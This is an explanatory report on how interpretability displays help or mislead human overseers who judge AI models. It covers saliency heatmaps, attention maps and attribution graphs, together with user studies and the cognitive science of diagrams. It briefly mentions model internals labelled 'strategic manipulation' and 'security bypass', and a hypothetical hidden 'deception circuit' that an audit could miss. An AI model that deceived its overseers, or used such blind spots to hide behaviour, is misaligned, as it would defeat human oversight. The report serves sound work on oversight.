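# Which Visual Representations Help People Understand the Inside of AI Models

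## What do overseers see when they look inside a model, and what would count as understanding it?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training sets the weights automatically. People choose the training procedure, but nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows, and reading the weights one by one reveals very little. Interpretability is the field of AI research that studies what a network has learned and why it behaves as it does. Researchers usually present their findings to other people as pictures, such as coloured text, synthetic images, pages of examples, maps, and diagrams of boxes and arrows. Many of these pictures are meant for overseers, the people who must judge what a model is doing or will do, such as auditors, safety researchers and deployers.

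*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of how the AI company Anthropic examined its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives examples of what overseers see. It lists patterns inside the model under labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". An overseer who sees the "strategic manipulation" pattern become active while the model writes code has to decide how useful the label is. That depends on what the pattern really is and whether seeing it helps the overseer judge the model better.

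### Activations, units, features and circuits

A language model first turns each word or word fragment, called a token, into a list of numbers. Each layer then computes an update from the list and adds it to the list. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. A unit is a single neuron or, in an image network, a channel, which is a set of neurons that detect the same pattern at different places in the picture. A unit responds to an input when its activation on that input is large.

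The simplest way to read a network would be to find out what each unit responds to, and this works for some units. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, gives the example of a neuron that is strongly active on the word "blue" and close to zero otherwise. If changing its activation also moves the model's output towards or away from blue things, the label "blue" is fair. Many other neurons respond strongly to several things that seem unrelated to humans, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic.

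The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, which each serve more than one concept, is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Two neurons are like the two axes of a sheet of graph paper, and three concepts are like three arrows drawn from its centre. At most two of the arrows can lie along the axes. The third has to use both neurons, so at least one neuron serves more than one concept. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

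A feature is a direction in a model's activations that researchers treat as standing for one concept, and it is active to the extent that the activations point that way. Researchers commonly find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much smaller network trained to copy the first network's activations. The copy passes through a middle layer with far more slots than there are numbers in the activations. Training penalizes both errors in the copy and the total activity in those slots, so the SAE learns to use only a few slots at a time, and each slot tends to respond to one recurring pattern. Researchers have extracted millions of features from large models this way. Many are easier to name than neurons, but an accurate copy of the activations does not prove that the model itself computes with these features.

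A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. It describes how the model uses the features it represents. In the standard example, a language model given the sequence A B C A B tends to predict C. In a small two-layer model, researchers traced this to two components working in sequence. The first copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also holds information about B. When the model reaches the second B, the second component finds the position with the matching information and makes the model more likely to predict the token there, which is C. Disabling components of the second kind damages this behaviour. Larger models do something similar with many more parts.

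### Six displays

Researchers show these internals to people in six main forms.

- A saliency heatmap is the input itself, with colour on each word or pixel according to its estimated influence on the output.
- A feature visualisation is a synthetic image that an algorithm adjusts until it activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible.
- A feature dashboard is a page about one feature, with its label, the texts that activate it most, a histogram of its activations and the output words it promotes.
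- A two-dimensional map has a dot for each feature, and the intention is that related features lie close together.
- A circuit diagram has boxes for components and arrows for the connections between them, and usually describes one behaviour across many inputs.
- An attribution graph covers a single prompt. Its nodes are active features and its arrows are estimated direct effects of one feature on another. Researchers often merge several features into one labelled box, a supernode, to make the graph readable.

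These displays help answer different questions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) notes that a saliency map can reveal that an output is sensitive to some part of the input without explaining the mechanism. A dashboard describes one feature but doesn't show what the rest of the network does with it. It makes little sense to ask which display is best before specifying the judgment it is supposed to improve.

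### Understanding as something a person can do

For a long time researchers judged explanations by whether they looked sensible. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, described this standard as "you'll know it when you see it" and proposed tests to replace it. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation, then predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the original output and identifies a change to the input that would alter it.

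Later experiments mostly reverse the second test. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) edited the input themselves and asked people what the model would do with the new version, because this is easier to score than free-form answers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same version of the test for language models. Both tests also apply to the inside of a network. A person who understands a unit should be able to predict which new images will activate it and how switching it off will affect the output.

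An overseer usually needs to find and repair a model's faults as well as predict its behaviour. Finding a fault means recognising that the model relies on something it should not, or locating the cause of a bad output. Choosing a repair means picking a change that removes the fault without affecting other behaviour. An overseer who finds a fault may still not find a repair that works. Barez and colleagues note that even when researchers have identified a mechanism and confirmed its causal role, they may be unable to control the behaviour reliably, partly because other components can take over the mechanism's function.

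The fifth measure is calibration, the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. Suppose an auditor gives 30 verdicts on whether a model will misbehave, says each time that she is 85% sure, and is right 20 times. Her accuracy is 67%, so she is overconfident by 18 percentage points. If she was equally accurate but only 70% sure before she saw a display, the display gave her 15 points of false confidence, because it made her surer without making her more accurate.

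People need a reason to state their confidence honestly. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) points out that only proper scoring rules reward people for reporting what they truly believe. A common rule of this kind sets the penalty as the square of the difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. At 85% confidence, the auditor's penalty is 0.15² = 0.0225 for each right verdict and 0.85² = 0.7225 for each wrong one, which averages about 0.256. Her overconfidence makes this slightly worse than the 0.25 that a colleague would get by saying "50%" every time and so admitting to knowing nothing.

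A gap of zero between confidence and accuracy is not enough either. Someone who always reports 67% confidence and is right 67% of the time is perfectly calibrated on average, but their confidence doesn't show which verdicts should be checked again.

Who takes the test and what task they do also matter. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish experiments with experts on a real task, experiments with lay people on a simplified task, and evaluations without people, which use a formal property such as sparsity as a stand-in for human understanding. The second is easier to run than the first, and the third is easier still, but using either means assuming that its results predict those of the harder evaluations.

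### Why ratings are not enough, and what to compare a display with

It is easiest to ask people whether a display was clear, whether it satisfied them, or whether they trust the model more. But their ratings can stay the same when their understanding changes. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested this with 189 people who had to choose the best age to claim US Social Security benefits. During ten practice scenarios, a third of them saw only the right answer. Another third also got an empty explanation, for example that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". The last third got a useful explanation, for example that a person with a long lifespan should file later to raise the monthly payment.

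All three groups then faced ten new scenarios without help. The average error was 2.52 years in the group that had received useful explanations, 3.05 years in the group with empty ones and 2.87 years in the group with none. Useful explanations clearly beat empty ones, and empty ones were no better than none. Yet the two groups that had received explanations were equally satisfied with the agent that gave them. Other ratings were somewhat related to performance, as people who did well tended to say that the practice had prepared them well, whichever explanations they had seen. The explanations were short texts about a benefits calculator, not displays of a network's internals such as attribution graphs, so the experiment is evidence about satisfaction ratings in general but not about any such display.

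Hase and Bansal found much the same with explanations of actual classifiers. They asked people to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its answer, and then compared the ratings with success at counterfactual simulation. On text, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, which is compatible with a modest link or with none. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, also reports that people consistently rate their own understanding lower after they have had to apply it.

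Accuracy can also mislead, because people can often predict a model quite well without any explanation. Hase and Bansal balanced their test items so that neither guessing nor giving the true answer would score above 50%. Before seeing any explanation, people were already right about 63% of the time on film reviews and 71% on tables of personal data. The combined display, which put four kinds of explanation together and got some of the highest ratings, raised accuracy on reviews by 3.8 points, with an uncertainty of about 11 points either way. Without that baseline, a researcher would have seen people scoring roughly 66% and might have credited the display with 16 points over chance. Only two of the five methods showed a clear benefit anywhere, one on the tables and the other in the counterfactual tests.

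So a study needs a condition in which overseers have no display but can still read the model's outputs. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI agents had to predict how a model would behave under changed conditions. The agents did no better with tools for reading activations than with transcripts alone. The experiment didn't test people, but studies of people should make the same comparison.

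Another check is to test a display whose content is meaningless. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Compared with no explanation, heatmaps over the words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13), and heatmaps that highlighted words at random raised it by 7 (3 to 10). The intervals overlap, so most of the benefit, and possibly all of it, did not depend on which words were highlighted.

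Few researchers run comparisons of this kind. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) drew the figure in their title, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, from 18,254 papers. In *Position*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) found that most of 607 papers that did include user studies lacked basics such as a baseline or a placebo explanation. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions in which explanations brought no significant improvement on average.

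### Three ways a display can fail

A display can fail to help because of the picture itself, how people read it, or how it relates to the decision they are making, and each problem needs a different fix.

The picture may misrepresent the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes an interpretation's faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning, from its plausibility, or how convincing it is to people. People easily confuse the two, but an interpretation can have either without the other. A separate text generator trained on explanations written by people will produce sentences that sound right, but nothing ties them to what the model computed. Similarly, a feature whose top examples all concern deception is plausible as a "deception" feature, but the model may not use it in later computation. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models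 Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) adds that plausibility depends on the user's knowledge and biases, which is why a user study can measure it. Faithfulness needs a different test, since people do not know what the model really computes.

Researchers test a display's faithfulness on the model itself. They switch off the parts that the display marks as important and check whether the behaviour disappears, or switch off everything else and check whether it remains. These tests are still indirect, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because different tests rely on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

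People can misread an accurate picture of a model. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports that it found no deception circuit. The report can be true of the part they examined, but a reader might wrongly conclude that the whole model has no such circuit. A more accurate diagram would not prevent this mistake, though stating plainly how much of the model the team examined might. Readers can also get less out of a display than it contains. Guo and colleagues trained two models, one with toxic comments in its training data and one without, and tested whether a reader could tell them apart from a few SAE features. They calculated that the three most important features contained nearly all the information needed, yet showing three features raised accuracy by only 2 points, and showing five raised it by 4. The reader was a language model standing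 in for people, so the results illustrate the method but don't show how well people would do.

In other cases, the person reads a faithful display correctly, but it is irrelevant to the question. One item in Hase and Bansal's test was a film review that began "A bittersweet film", which the classifier had marked as positive. One type of explanation gave the rule "if the word 'bittersweet' is present, expect a positive verdict". People then had to predict the verdict on an edited review in which "teary" replaced "bittersweet". The rule could be correct and still not apply to a sentence without that word. Across all explanation types, 7 of 13 answers to this item were right, and no type improved on the answers people had given before.

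Guo and colleagues turn this last point into a measure. They define the value of an explanation as the average score of people's decisions with it minus the average score without it. By this measure, even an accurate dashboard has no value to an overseer who would release the model whatever it showed. They also prove that an explanation derived from the input and output adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both and knows how they relate to the truth. Such explanations can help real people only because people don't use all the information they have, so it is worth finding out how much they miss before running a study. In the hotel-review task they missed a great deal, and explanations had room to help. When people judged whether product reviews were positive, the explanations held almost nothing they had not already used, and accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 points.

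### A protocol for testing people

Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for evaluating work on model internals. Four of its five dimensions concern the model: whether importance scores match real effects, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, whether the result is stable, and whether the identified parts are causally responsible. The fifth, human interpretability, is whether explanations improve people's understanding, predictions and decisions.

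Four tasks can test how well people understand a model. In the prediction task, people see explanations and predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. The score is the probability of a correct prediction with the explanation minus the probability without it. In the identification task, people look for the cause of faulty outputs, and the researcher records their accuracy and time. In the intervention task, they propose fixes, and the researcher counts how many work. In the agreement task, several people describe the same material, such as the texts that most activate a feature, and the researcher measures how closely their descriptions match each other and a machine-written one.

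The first three tasks correspond closely to forward simulation, finding a fault and choosing a repair. Agreement is weaker evidence because several people can settle on the same wrong label, especially when they all look at the same selectively chosen examples. None of the four tasks includes a question about how sure people are, so a researcher who wanted to detect false confidence would have to add one.

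Barez and colleagues acknowledge that human studies are slow and expensive, and that a method that does well on one kind of task may do badly on another. Expertise can also distort the results, because an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may be opaque to a specialist in medicine or law, and vice versa. Hase and Bansal's 32 participants were undergraduates who had all taken a course in computer science or statistics. We don't know how a professional auditor, or a hospital manager deciding whether to buy the system, would have done on the same test.

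## Why can a picture make reasoning easier, and how can it mislead?

A list with one line for each node and each arrow in an attribution graph would contain the same facts about the model as the graph. An ideal reasoner, like the one in the proof by Guo and colleagues, would do equally well with either, because it would immediately see everything that follows from those facts. But people have to look for the facts they need, notice how they fit together and work out what follows. A picture can reduce that work, though it can also lead people to conclusions that the facts don't support.

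Most research on how pictures help or mislead reasoning is older than the displays that overseers now use. It concerns pulleys, geometry, puzzles and graphs of scientific data, so it can suggest which displays of a model should help, but it can't show that they do.

### The same information at different costs

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, distinguish two kinds of equivalence between representations. Two representations are informationally equivalent if a person could reconstruct either one from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, every conclusion that is quick and easy to draw from one is also quick and easy to draw from the other. A text and a diagram can contain exactly the same information, yet readers may have to do much more work to draw a conclusion from one than from the other.

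To compare that work, Larkin and Simon described two ways of storing the same facts. A text puts them in a single sequence, while a diagram gives each one a location on a surface. A reader who looks at a location in the diagram gets everything stored there. The reader's knowledge consists of rules, each of which gives a conclusion when certain conditions hold. Using a rule takes three operations: search finds facts that might meet the conditions, recognition matches them to the conditions, and inference adds the conclusion to what the reader knows. Larkin and Simon argued that texts and diagrams differ mainly in how much work search and recognition take. Once the reader has the right facts, the same rule gives the same conclusion in either format.

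Their example of search is a pulley problem. A small weight hangs from one end of a rope that runs over pulley A, and the other end helps hold up a large weight. Pulley A hangs from a second rope, which runs over pulley B and under pulley C to the ceiling. The large weight also hangs from pulley C. The task is to find how heavy the large weight must be for everything to balance.

Suppose the small weight weighs 1. Its rope then has a tension of 1 on both sides of pulley A, so pulley A pulls on the rope above it with a force of 2. The tension in that rope stays at 2 as it runs over B and under C. Two lengths of this rope hold up pulley C, so C can support 4. The large weight hangs from pulley C and from the end of the first rope, so it must weigh 4 + 1 = 5.

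Each of these steps is easy, but following them in words is tedious. Larkin and Simon counted the facts a simple program would have to check if it worked through a list, and the seven steps took 138 checks. The first step alone took 25, because the program had to read the whole list to make sure no other rope held the small weight before it could conclude that one rope carried all of it. In the diagram, whatever holds up a weight is next to it, so the program never had more than two neighbouring places to look, and any wrong attempt failed immediately. The diagram also made names unnecessary because it shows each rope once, while a list has to repeat a rope's label to show that two lines concern the same rope.

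A geometry problem shows how much work recognition can take. Two lines cross a pair of parallel lines and meet at a point between them, and the task is to prove that the two resulting triangles are congruent. The problem's wording doesn't mention the triangles' sides or angles. A computer program that started from 15 given facts had to add 78 more, about points, segments, angles and triangles, before it could use the theorems, which then added only 10. Someone looking at a drawing sees the triangles immediately, and Larkin and Simon assumed that the eye supplies such facts at "essentially zero cost".

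These counts describe programs that search in a particular way, and Larkin and Simon did not time any people. They did observe that when they gave people the pulley problem, everyone drew a sketch on paper.

Pulleys and triangles have shapes that a drawing can copy, but features in a neural network do not. Larkin and Simon thought that diagrams of abstract things could work the same way, and gave the example of supply and demand. In the usual graph, height stands for price, and the market price is where the rising supply curve crosses the falling demand curve. A tax on each unit sold raises the supply curve by the amount of the tax but raises the crossing point by less, so a reader can see without calculation that buyers will pay only part of the tax. This works because the graph's designer gave height a meaning that suits the question. Larkin and Simon warn that every diagram makes some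 conclusions easy, but not necessarily useful ones.

### An illustration with seven nodes

Suppose, for example, that a small graph has seven nodes, A to G, and nine arrows, listed in no particular order: E→G, A→C, D→F, B→E, F→G, A→B, C→E, E→F, B→D. No node has more than two arrows leaving it. A reader wants to follow a three-step path from A and to know every available arrow at each node before choosing one.

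With the list, the reader has to read all nine lines at each step, since the last line might hold another arrow from the same node. Three steps take 3 × 9 = 27 readings. In a diagram, the arrows that leave a node are all drawn from that node, so the reader checks only those, at most two per step. Three steps then take at most 3 × 2 = 6 readings. The path A→B→E→G takes 6, and A→C→E→G takes 5, because only one arrow leaves C.

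Some of this advantage comes from sorting, which a list can have too. In a list sorted by starting node, all the arrows from A appear together. But to find the arrows that arrive at G, the reader would still have to go through all nine lines. In the diagram, each arrow touches both of its nodes, so one drawing works for both searches.

Now suppose the graph has 1,000 nodes and 5,000 arrows, with five arrows leaving each node. Counted the same way, three steps take 15,000 readings with the list and 15 with the diagram. The diagram's advantage would grow from a factor of 4.5 to a factor of 1,000, but only if the reader can see where each arrow starts and ends. When 5,000 arrows share a page, they cross and cover one another, and a reader who loses an arrow halfway has to start again. Even a reader who can trace any path has to choose which one to trace, and that gets harder as more arrows leave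 each node. With two arrows leaving each node, there are at most 2³ = 8 paths of three steps from any starting point, with five there are at most 125, and with fifty there are at most 125,000.

Designers can delete weak arrows and merge nodes until the diagram is legible. The diagram then contains less information than the full list, which is part of why it is easier to read. Designers can also let a computer search the list and draw only the neighbours of whichever node the reader selects. This keeps all the information available, but the reader never sees the whole graph at once. Experiments are needed to determine how large a graph people can follow.

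### Letting the page do some of the thinking

Larkin and Simon modelled the reader as a program that looks things up in a diagram. In *External Cognition* (1996), Scaife and Rogers objected that this model leaves out much of the interaction between the person and the page. They used the term "external cognition" to mean thinking that depends on both, and described three ways a drawing can contribute to it.

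A picture can reduce the mental effort that a problem requires, which is called computational offloading. For example, a drawing of two triangles saves the reader from having to imagine them. A drawing also stays still while a person thinks about it. *Diagrammatic Reasoning*, Bechtel's survey of how scientists use diagrams, describes an experiment by Chambers and Reisberg with the well-known figure that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. People saw it so briefly that they noticed only one of the animals. None of them could find the other in their mental image, even with hints, but all of them found it when they drew the figure from memory.

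Re-representation changes the form of a problem, making it easier or harder while keeping its underlying structure. Multiplying 73 by 27 is easier than multiplying LXXIII by XXVII. Bechtel gives a less obvious example. Two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. If the numbers are arranged in a suitable 3-by-3 square, every winning set forms a line, so the game has the same structure as noughts and crosses. Zhang had people play both versions against a computer that never lost. They took much longer to discover how to force a draw in the number version, where they had to add many combinations in their heads instead of looking for lines.

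Scaife and Rogers call the third contribution graphical constraining. The parts of a drawing can be combined in only some ways, and if these match what the problem allows, the drawing rules out mistakes. Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, tested a physical version of this idea with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move three objects of different sizes between three places. They may move only one object at a time, take only the largest object from any place, and put an object only where it will be the largest.

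Eighteen students solved three versions of the puzzle. With oranges on plates, they had to memorise all three rules. With rings on poles, they had to memorise only two, because a ring with another on top of it can't move. With full cups of coffee, they had to memorise only the rule about moving one object at a time, because putting a small cup on a larger one would have spilled the coffee. The more rules the objects enforced, the faster the students solved the puzzle, and the fewer moves and errors they made. The difference between the oranges and the cups was clear, but the difference between the rings and the cups could have been due to chance. The only rules the students broke were ones they had to memorise.

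The cups also seem to have helped students find a good strategy. In 16 of the 18 games with cups, students moved the smallest object to its final place first, compared with 11 games with oranges and 10 with rings.

In another experiment, Zhang and Norman varied whether the location, size or colour of objects carried the information that the rules required. The 36 students found solutions faster and made fewer errors with location than with size or colour. If the same is true of diagrams, designers should use position for whatever matters most to the task. For example, a circuit diagram could place a model's layers in order from bottom to top. Information in a single pass through the model moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a downward arrow would stand out as a mistake.

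### Matching the display to the task

By the early 1990s, researchers had run many experiments on whether people make better decisions with graphs or with tables, and the results conflicted. In 1991 the information systems researcher Iris Vessey proposed an explanation that she called cognitive fit. People solve a problem faster and more accurately when the display emphasises the kind of information the task requires. Graphs emphasise relationships, which helps people spot a trend, while tables emphasise separate values, which helps people look one up. When the display and the task don't match, people have to convert one kind of information into the other in their heads, which takes time and causes errors.

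Bechtel reports that many studies have found that people read single values faster and more accurately from bar graphs but detect trends better in line graphs. When a line graph shows how noise and room temperature affect test scores, people tend to notice the effect of whichever variable is on the horizontal axis, even though the data are the same either way.

Scientists often deal with this by drawing the same data several times. Bechtel describes a study of the brain cells that control the daily rhythms of mice. To find out whether the cells kept time with one another, the researchers made them glow when a particular clock gene was active. A line graph showed how brightly each cell glowed over time, but it was hard to read with even five cells. A heatmap with a row for each cell had room for 25, but no longer showed how strong each peak was. A circular plot kept only the time of each cell's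 peak, which made it obvious that normal cells peaked together and that cells without a certain receptor did not. Each format discarded information and made a narrower question easier to answer.

An overseer has similar reasons to use more than one display. An arrow diagram should be good for finding a route by which a feature influences an output. A short table of numbers would probably be better for finding out which of two features has the larger effect, and by how much.

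### Who can read the picture

Someone who hardly knows chess sees a chessboard as a set of pieces on squares. An expert also sees open files, which are columns of empty squares running from the player's side of the board towards the opponent's. The beginner can see the same empty squares, but Larkin and Simon explain that the expert has learned a rule for grouping them, which is to start at an empty square in the first row, follow the column until a piece blocks it, and remember the result as one thing. Physics teachers often complain that students refuse to draw diagrams, and Larkin and Simon give a similar explanation, that a diagram is largely useless to students who have not learned how to draw conclusions from it.

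How easy a display is to read therefore depends on who is reading it. Bechtel describes experiments with a graph of an object's position over time, in which the line is level, slopes down and becomes level again. This means that the object was at rest, moved at a constant speed and then stopped. People with low scores on tests of spatial ability instead described something like a car driving along a flat road, down a hill and along another flat road. None of them read the graph correctly, but everyone with high scores did. In a later comparison of professionals, artists tended to make the same mistake, while all the scientists read the graph correctly.

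The apparent natural advantage of pictures may come partly from practice. Scaife and Rogers cite an objection by Koedinger and Anderson to the idea that seeing takes almost no effort. Drawing conclusions by eye may seem easier than drawing them from symbols only because people have had far more practice at it. Larkin and Simon's counts can't settle this because Larkin and Simon assume that seeing takes no effort.

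Scaife and Rogers use the term "resemblance fallacy" for the assumption that a picture will help because it looks like the thing it represents. In one experiment they discuss, people had to say how a ball would move after leaving a curved tube. With a still picture, they often chose a curved path. When they watched animations of several possible paths, they nearly always picked the correct, straight one. But people who saw the animation first did no better on the still picture afterwards than people who had never seen the animation. They could recognise the correct motion when they saw it, but they had not learned to predict it from a still picture.

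Whether a diagram helps can depend on its form. Bauer and Johnson-Laird gave people logic problems that required them to keep track of several possibilities. Diagrams with abstract symbols made no difference, but people became faster and more accurate when the researchers turned the problems into electrical circuits with switches or jigsaws with missing pieces. Bauer and Johnson-Laird believed the new diagrams helped people compare the possibilities. Scaife and Rogers think it more likely that the diagrams and their instructions replaced the original problems with simpler ones. That may be the best possible result for a designer, but a researcher who wants to know whether people understand the original problem has reason to test them on that problem too.

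### Free rides and unwarranted conclusions

Suppose all the auditors in a company are employees, and no employees are contractors. A drawing can show this with a circle for auditors inside a circle for employees, and a circle for contractors outside both. The drawing also shows that no auditor is a contractor, because those two circles don't touch. The person who drew the first two facts gets this third one without any further work.

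Logicians call this a free ride. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Diagrams and Diagrammatical Reasoning* (2001), Barwise and Shimojima introduced the term in 1995, and Shimojima developed it later. The concept explains more exactly what Larkin and Simon meant by reading a conclusion off a diagram. The conclusion about auditors and contractors is valid because the circles follow the same logic as the groups. If one circle is inside another, anything wholly outside the outer circle must also be outside the inner one, just as anyone who is not an employee cannot be one of the auditors.

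If the second fact is instead that some employees are engineers, the two statements don't settle whether any auditor is an engineer. But the engineers' circle must either overlap the auditors' circle or miss it. If it misses, the drawing seems to show that no auditor is an engineer. A reader will take in this conclusion as quickly as the correct one about contractors, and nothing in the drawing shows that only the one about contractors follows from the facts.

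An ordinary diagram has to show one specific case, whereas a sentence can leave a question open. Stenning and Oberlander built a theory of diagrams on this property, which they called specificity. Specificity helps make diagrams useful. Scaife and Rogers quote them as saying that diagrams "limit abstraction and thereby aid processibility". A reader who can look at one definite arrangement does not have to keep several in mind. But Scaife and Rogers also note that people who have formed one picture that fits the facts are unlikely to form others that fit equally well. Someone who sees the drawing with the engineers may never think of the version in which the circles overlap.

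People can reduce the risk by agreeing on rules for reading the diagram. In a Venn diagram, for example, all the circles overlap from the start, and shading marks the regions known to be empty. An unshaded region may or may not have anything in it, so the question about the auditors and engineers stays open. Readers have to learn what shading means, and can no longer rely on whether circles touch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by Shin and by Hammer in the 1990s which proved that diagrams with strict rules can be as logically reliable as systems of symbols. Mistakes become likely when readers don't know which properties of a drawing have a meaning, or when the drawing has no clear rules.

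Even very familiar formats can mislead. A line between two points suggests values in between. Bechtel reports that when Zacks and Tversky used a line graph to show the average heights of men and women, some people described it with sentences such as "The more male a person is, the taller he/she is". The averages were correct, but the line joining them created the false idea of a scale from female to male.

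### How scientists reason with mechanism diagrams

Circuit diagrams and attribution graphs are closest in form to the diagrams biologists draw of mechanisms. Bechtel's main example shows how a mammal's cells keep time. The cell uses two genes, Per and Cry, to make two proteins, PER and CRY. The proteins join, enter the nucleus and block the activity that switches on their genes. Production then falls, and as the amount of PER and CRY drops, the block weakens and the genes become active again. One cycle takes about 24 hours.

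Biologists read such a diagram by starting at one part and following the arrows, imagining what each part does to the next. Bechtel calls this mental animation. To study how people do it, Hegarty asked them how one part of a pulley system would move when someone pulled the rope, and tracked their eyes while they worked out the answer. The more steps there were between the rope and the part in question, the longer people took and the more errors they made, which suggests that they imagined the parts moving one after another. They were also slower and less accurate when they had to reason from a later part to an earlier one.

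An overseer who works back from a model's bad output to its cause is reasoning backwards in this way. If Hegarty's result carries over, the overseer should do better by going through the chain again from the beginning after finding a possible cause.

Mental animation quickly becomes difficult as a diagram gets more complex. A reader can follow the loop through PER and CRY, but the full diagram has a second loop, signals from outside the cell and several proteins that break others down. Bechtel writes that researchers often use computational models to find out what all of these do together. They use the diagram to choose the equations, then have a computer calculate the behaviour. Someone reading an attribution graph has the same difficulty when several paths lead to the same output and some cancel others out.

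Biologists also rely on conventions that an outsider might not guess. In the diagram of the clock, the line around the nucleus represents a real boundary, and an arrow across it means that something moves in or out. Otherwise, the positions of the shapes don't show where things are in the cell. Two ovals contain question marks because the researchers suspected that something attaches to CRY before the cell breaks CRY down, but did not know what. A question mark partly solves the problem of specificity because it lets a drawing include a part without identifying it.

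Scientists also change these diagrams, adding a part or redirecting an arrow to ask what would happen if the mechanism worked that way. Used like this, a diagram is a proposal that someone can test. Bechtel cautions that experiments on how people reason with diagrams have mostly used simpler pictures and tasks than working scientists deal with, which leaves much unknown about how an expert reasons while studying a complicated figure for an hour.

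### Four questions to put to any display of a model

1. **Which judgment is the display for, and does it bring together the facts which that judgment needs?** An attribution graph can't tell an overseer how often a feature is active, for example, because that takes counts from many texts.

2. **What does a reader have to know already?** A researcher who has studied hundreds of feature dashboards may notice a pattern in one as easily as a chess player notices an open file, while a newcomer sees only a list of sentences.

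3. **Which properties of the drawing stand for something in the model?** Position, distance, size, colour and the direction of arrows may each have a meaning or have none, and people will draw conclusions from them either way. Two dots on a map of features may be close together for reasons that have little to do with the model.

4. **What did the designer leave out, and what did the drawing have to make definite?** If there is no arrow between two nodes, the effect may be absent or too small to draw, or nobody may have measured it. When researchers merge features into a supernode, each feature has to be either inside the box or outside it, even if the evidence is unclear. A designer who marks such cases, as biologists do with question marks, gives the reader a way to tell a finding from a gap.

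## Do heatmaps over words and pixels help people judge a model?

A saliency heatmap keeps the words or pixels where they were in the input and shows information about the model only through the strength of the colour. This makes it easy to look at without training, but it may not help people judge the model.

### How researchers compute the colours

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a score S for the class "wolf". The simplest method measures how quickly the score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter or darker. This rate of change is called the gradient, and the saliency of pixel *i* is its size:

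sᵢ = |∂S / ∂xᵢ|

If making a pixel brighter by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03, the pixel's saliency is 3. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all the pixels. Words have no brightness, so researchers compute a gradient for each of the numbers that represent a word and combine them into one value.

Occlusion is the main alternative. The researcher covers or deletes one part of the input at a time, runs the model again and records how far the score falls. For a text of 150 words, this takes 151 runs, one for the full text and one for each deleted word. The researcher must also choose how to fill the gap, and filling part of an image with grey may give a different result from blurring it.

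Gradients and deletion can both miss words that affect the score. For example, suppose a review has two words of praise, each worth 1 point, and a classifier adds up the points but caps the score at 1. Slightly weakening either word doesn't change the score, because the total is still above 1, so both gradients are zero. Deleting either word doesn't change the score either, but deleting both lowers it from 1 to 0. A method called integrated gradients avoids this problem by starting from a blank input, strengthening both words together and adding up the gradients along the way. The score rises until each word is at half strength and then stays at 1, so each word gets a credit of 0.5.

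An attention map displays numbers that the model used, so it involves no such estimate. Language models contain components called attention heads, which collect information for each token from the tokens before it. A head gives each of these earlier tokens a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and the map colours the tokens by weight. But a weight only determines how much the head takes from a token. It doesn't show what the head takes or whether later layers use it.

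Even a small model also produces many attention maps. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a single text produces 144 maps. Averaging them gives one picture, but it mixes heads that do different jobs, and some of its strongest colours may have little to do with meaning. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, found that average attention fell as the distance between tokens grew, then jumped at exactly 100 tokens. In one model, it was more than three times as high at 100 tokens as at five. This happened because some of the measurements at 100 tokens were of attention to the start of the text, which models tend to attend to heavily whatever it contains.

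### Do the colours match the model?

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed sanity checks for heatmaps. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroyed everything it had learned, and compared the heatmaps from before and after. Plain gradients passed this check, but some other methods produced nearly the same heatmap both times. Those heatmaps looked sensible because they traced the outlines of objects in the photograph, and they would have looked just as sensible for an untrained network.

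In 2019, Jain and Wallace showed that they could often change a classifier's attention weights considerably with little effect on its predictions, and concluded that the weights were not faithful explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that the weights could still be explanatory, since a model can have several ways to reach an answer and its actual weights may reflect the one it used.

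Researchers have not fully settled the matter, but few now treat raw attention weights as an explanation. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) cites several studies that concluded standard attention methods can't provide true explanations of a model's decisions. Other researchers use the weights as one part of an explanation. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes a method that multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, so that a large weight gets a strong colour only if increasing it would have raised the output.

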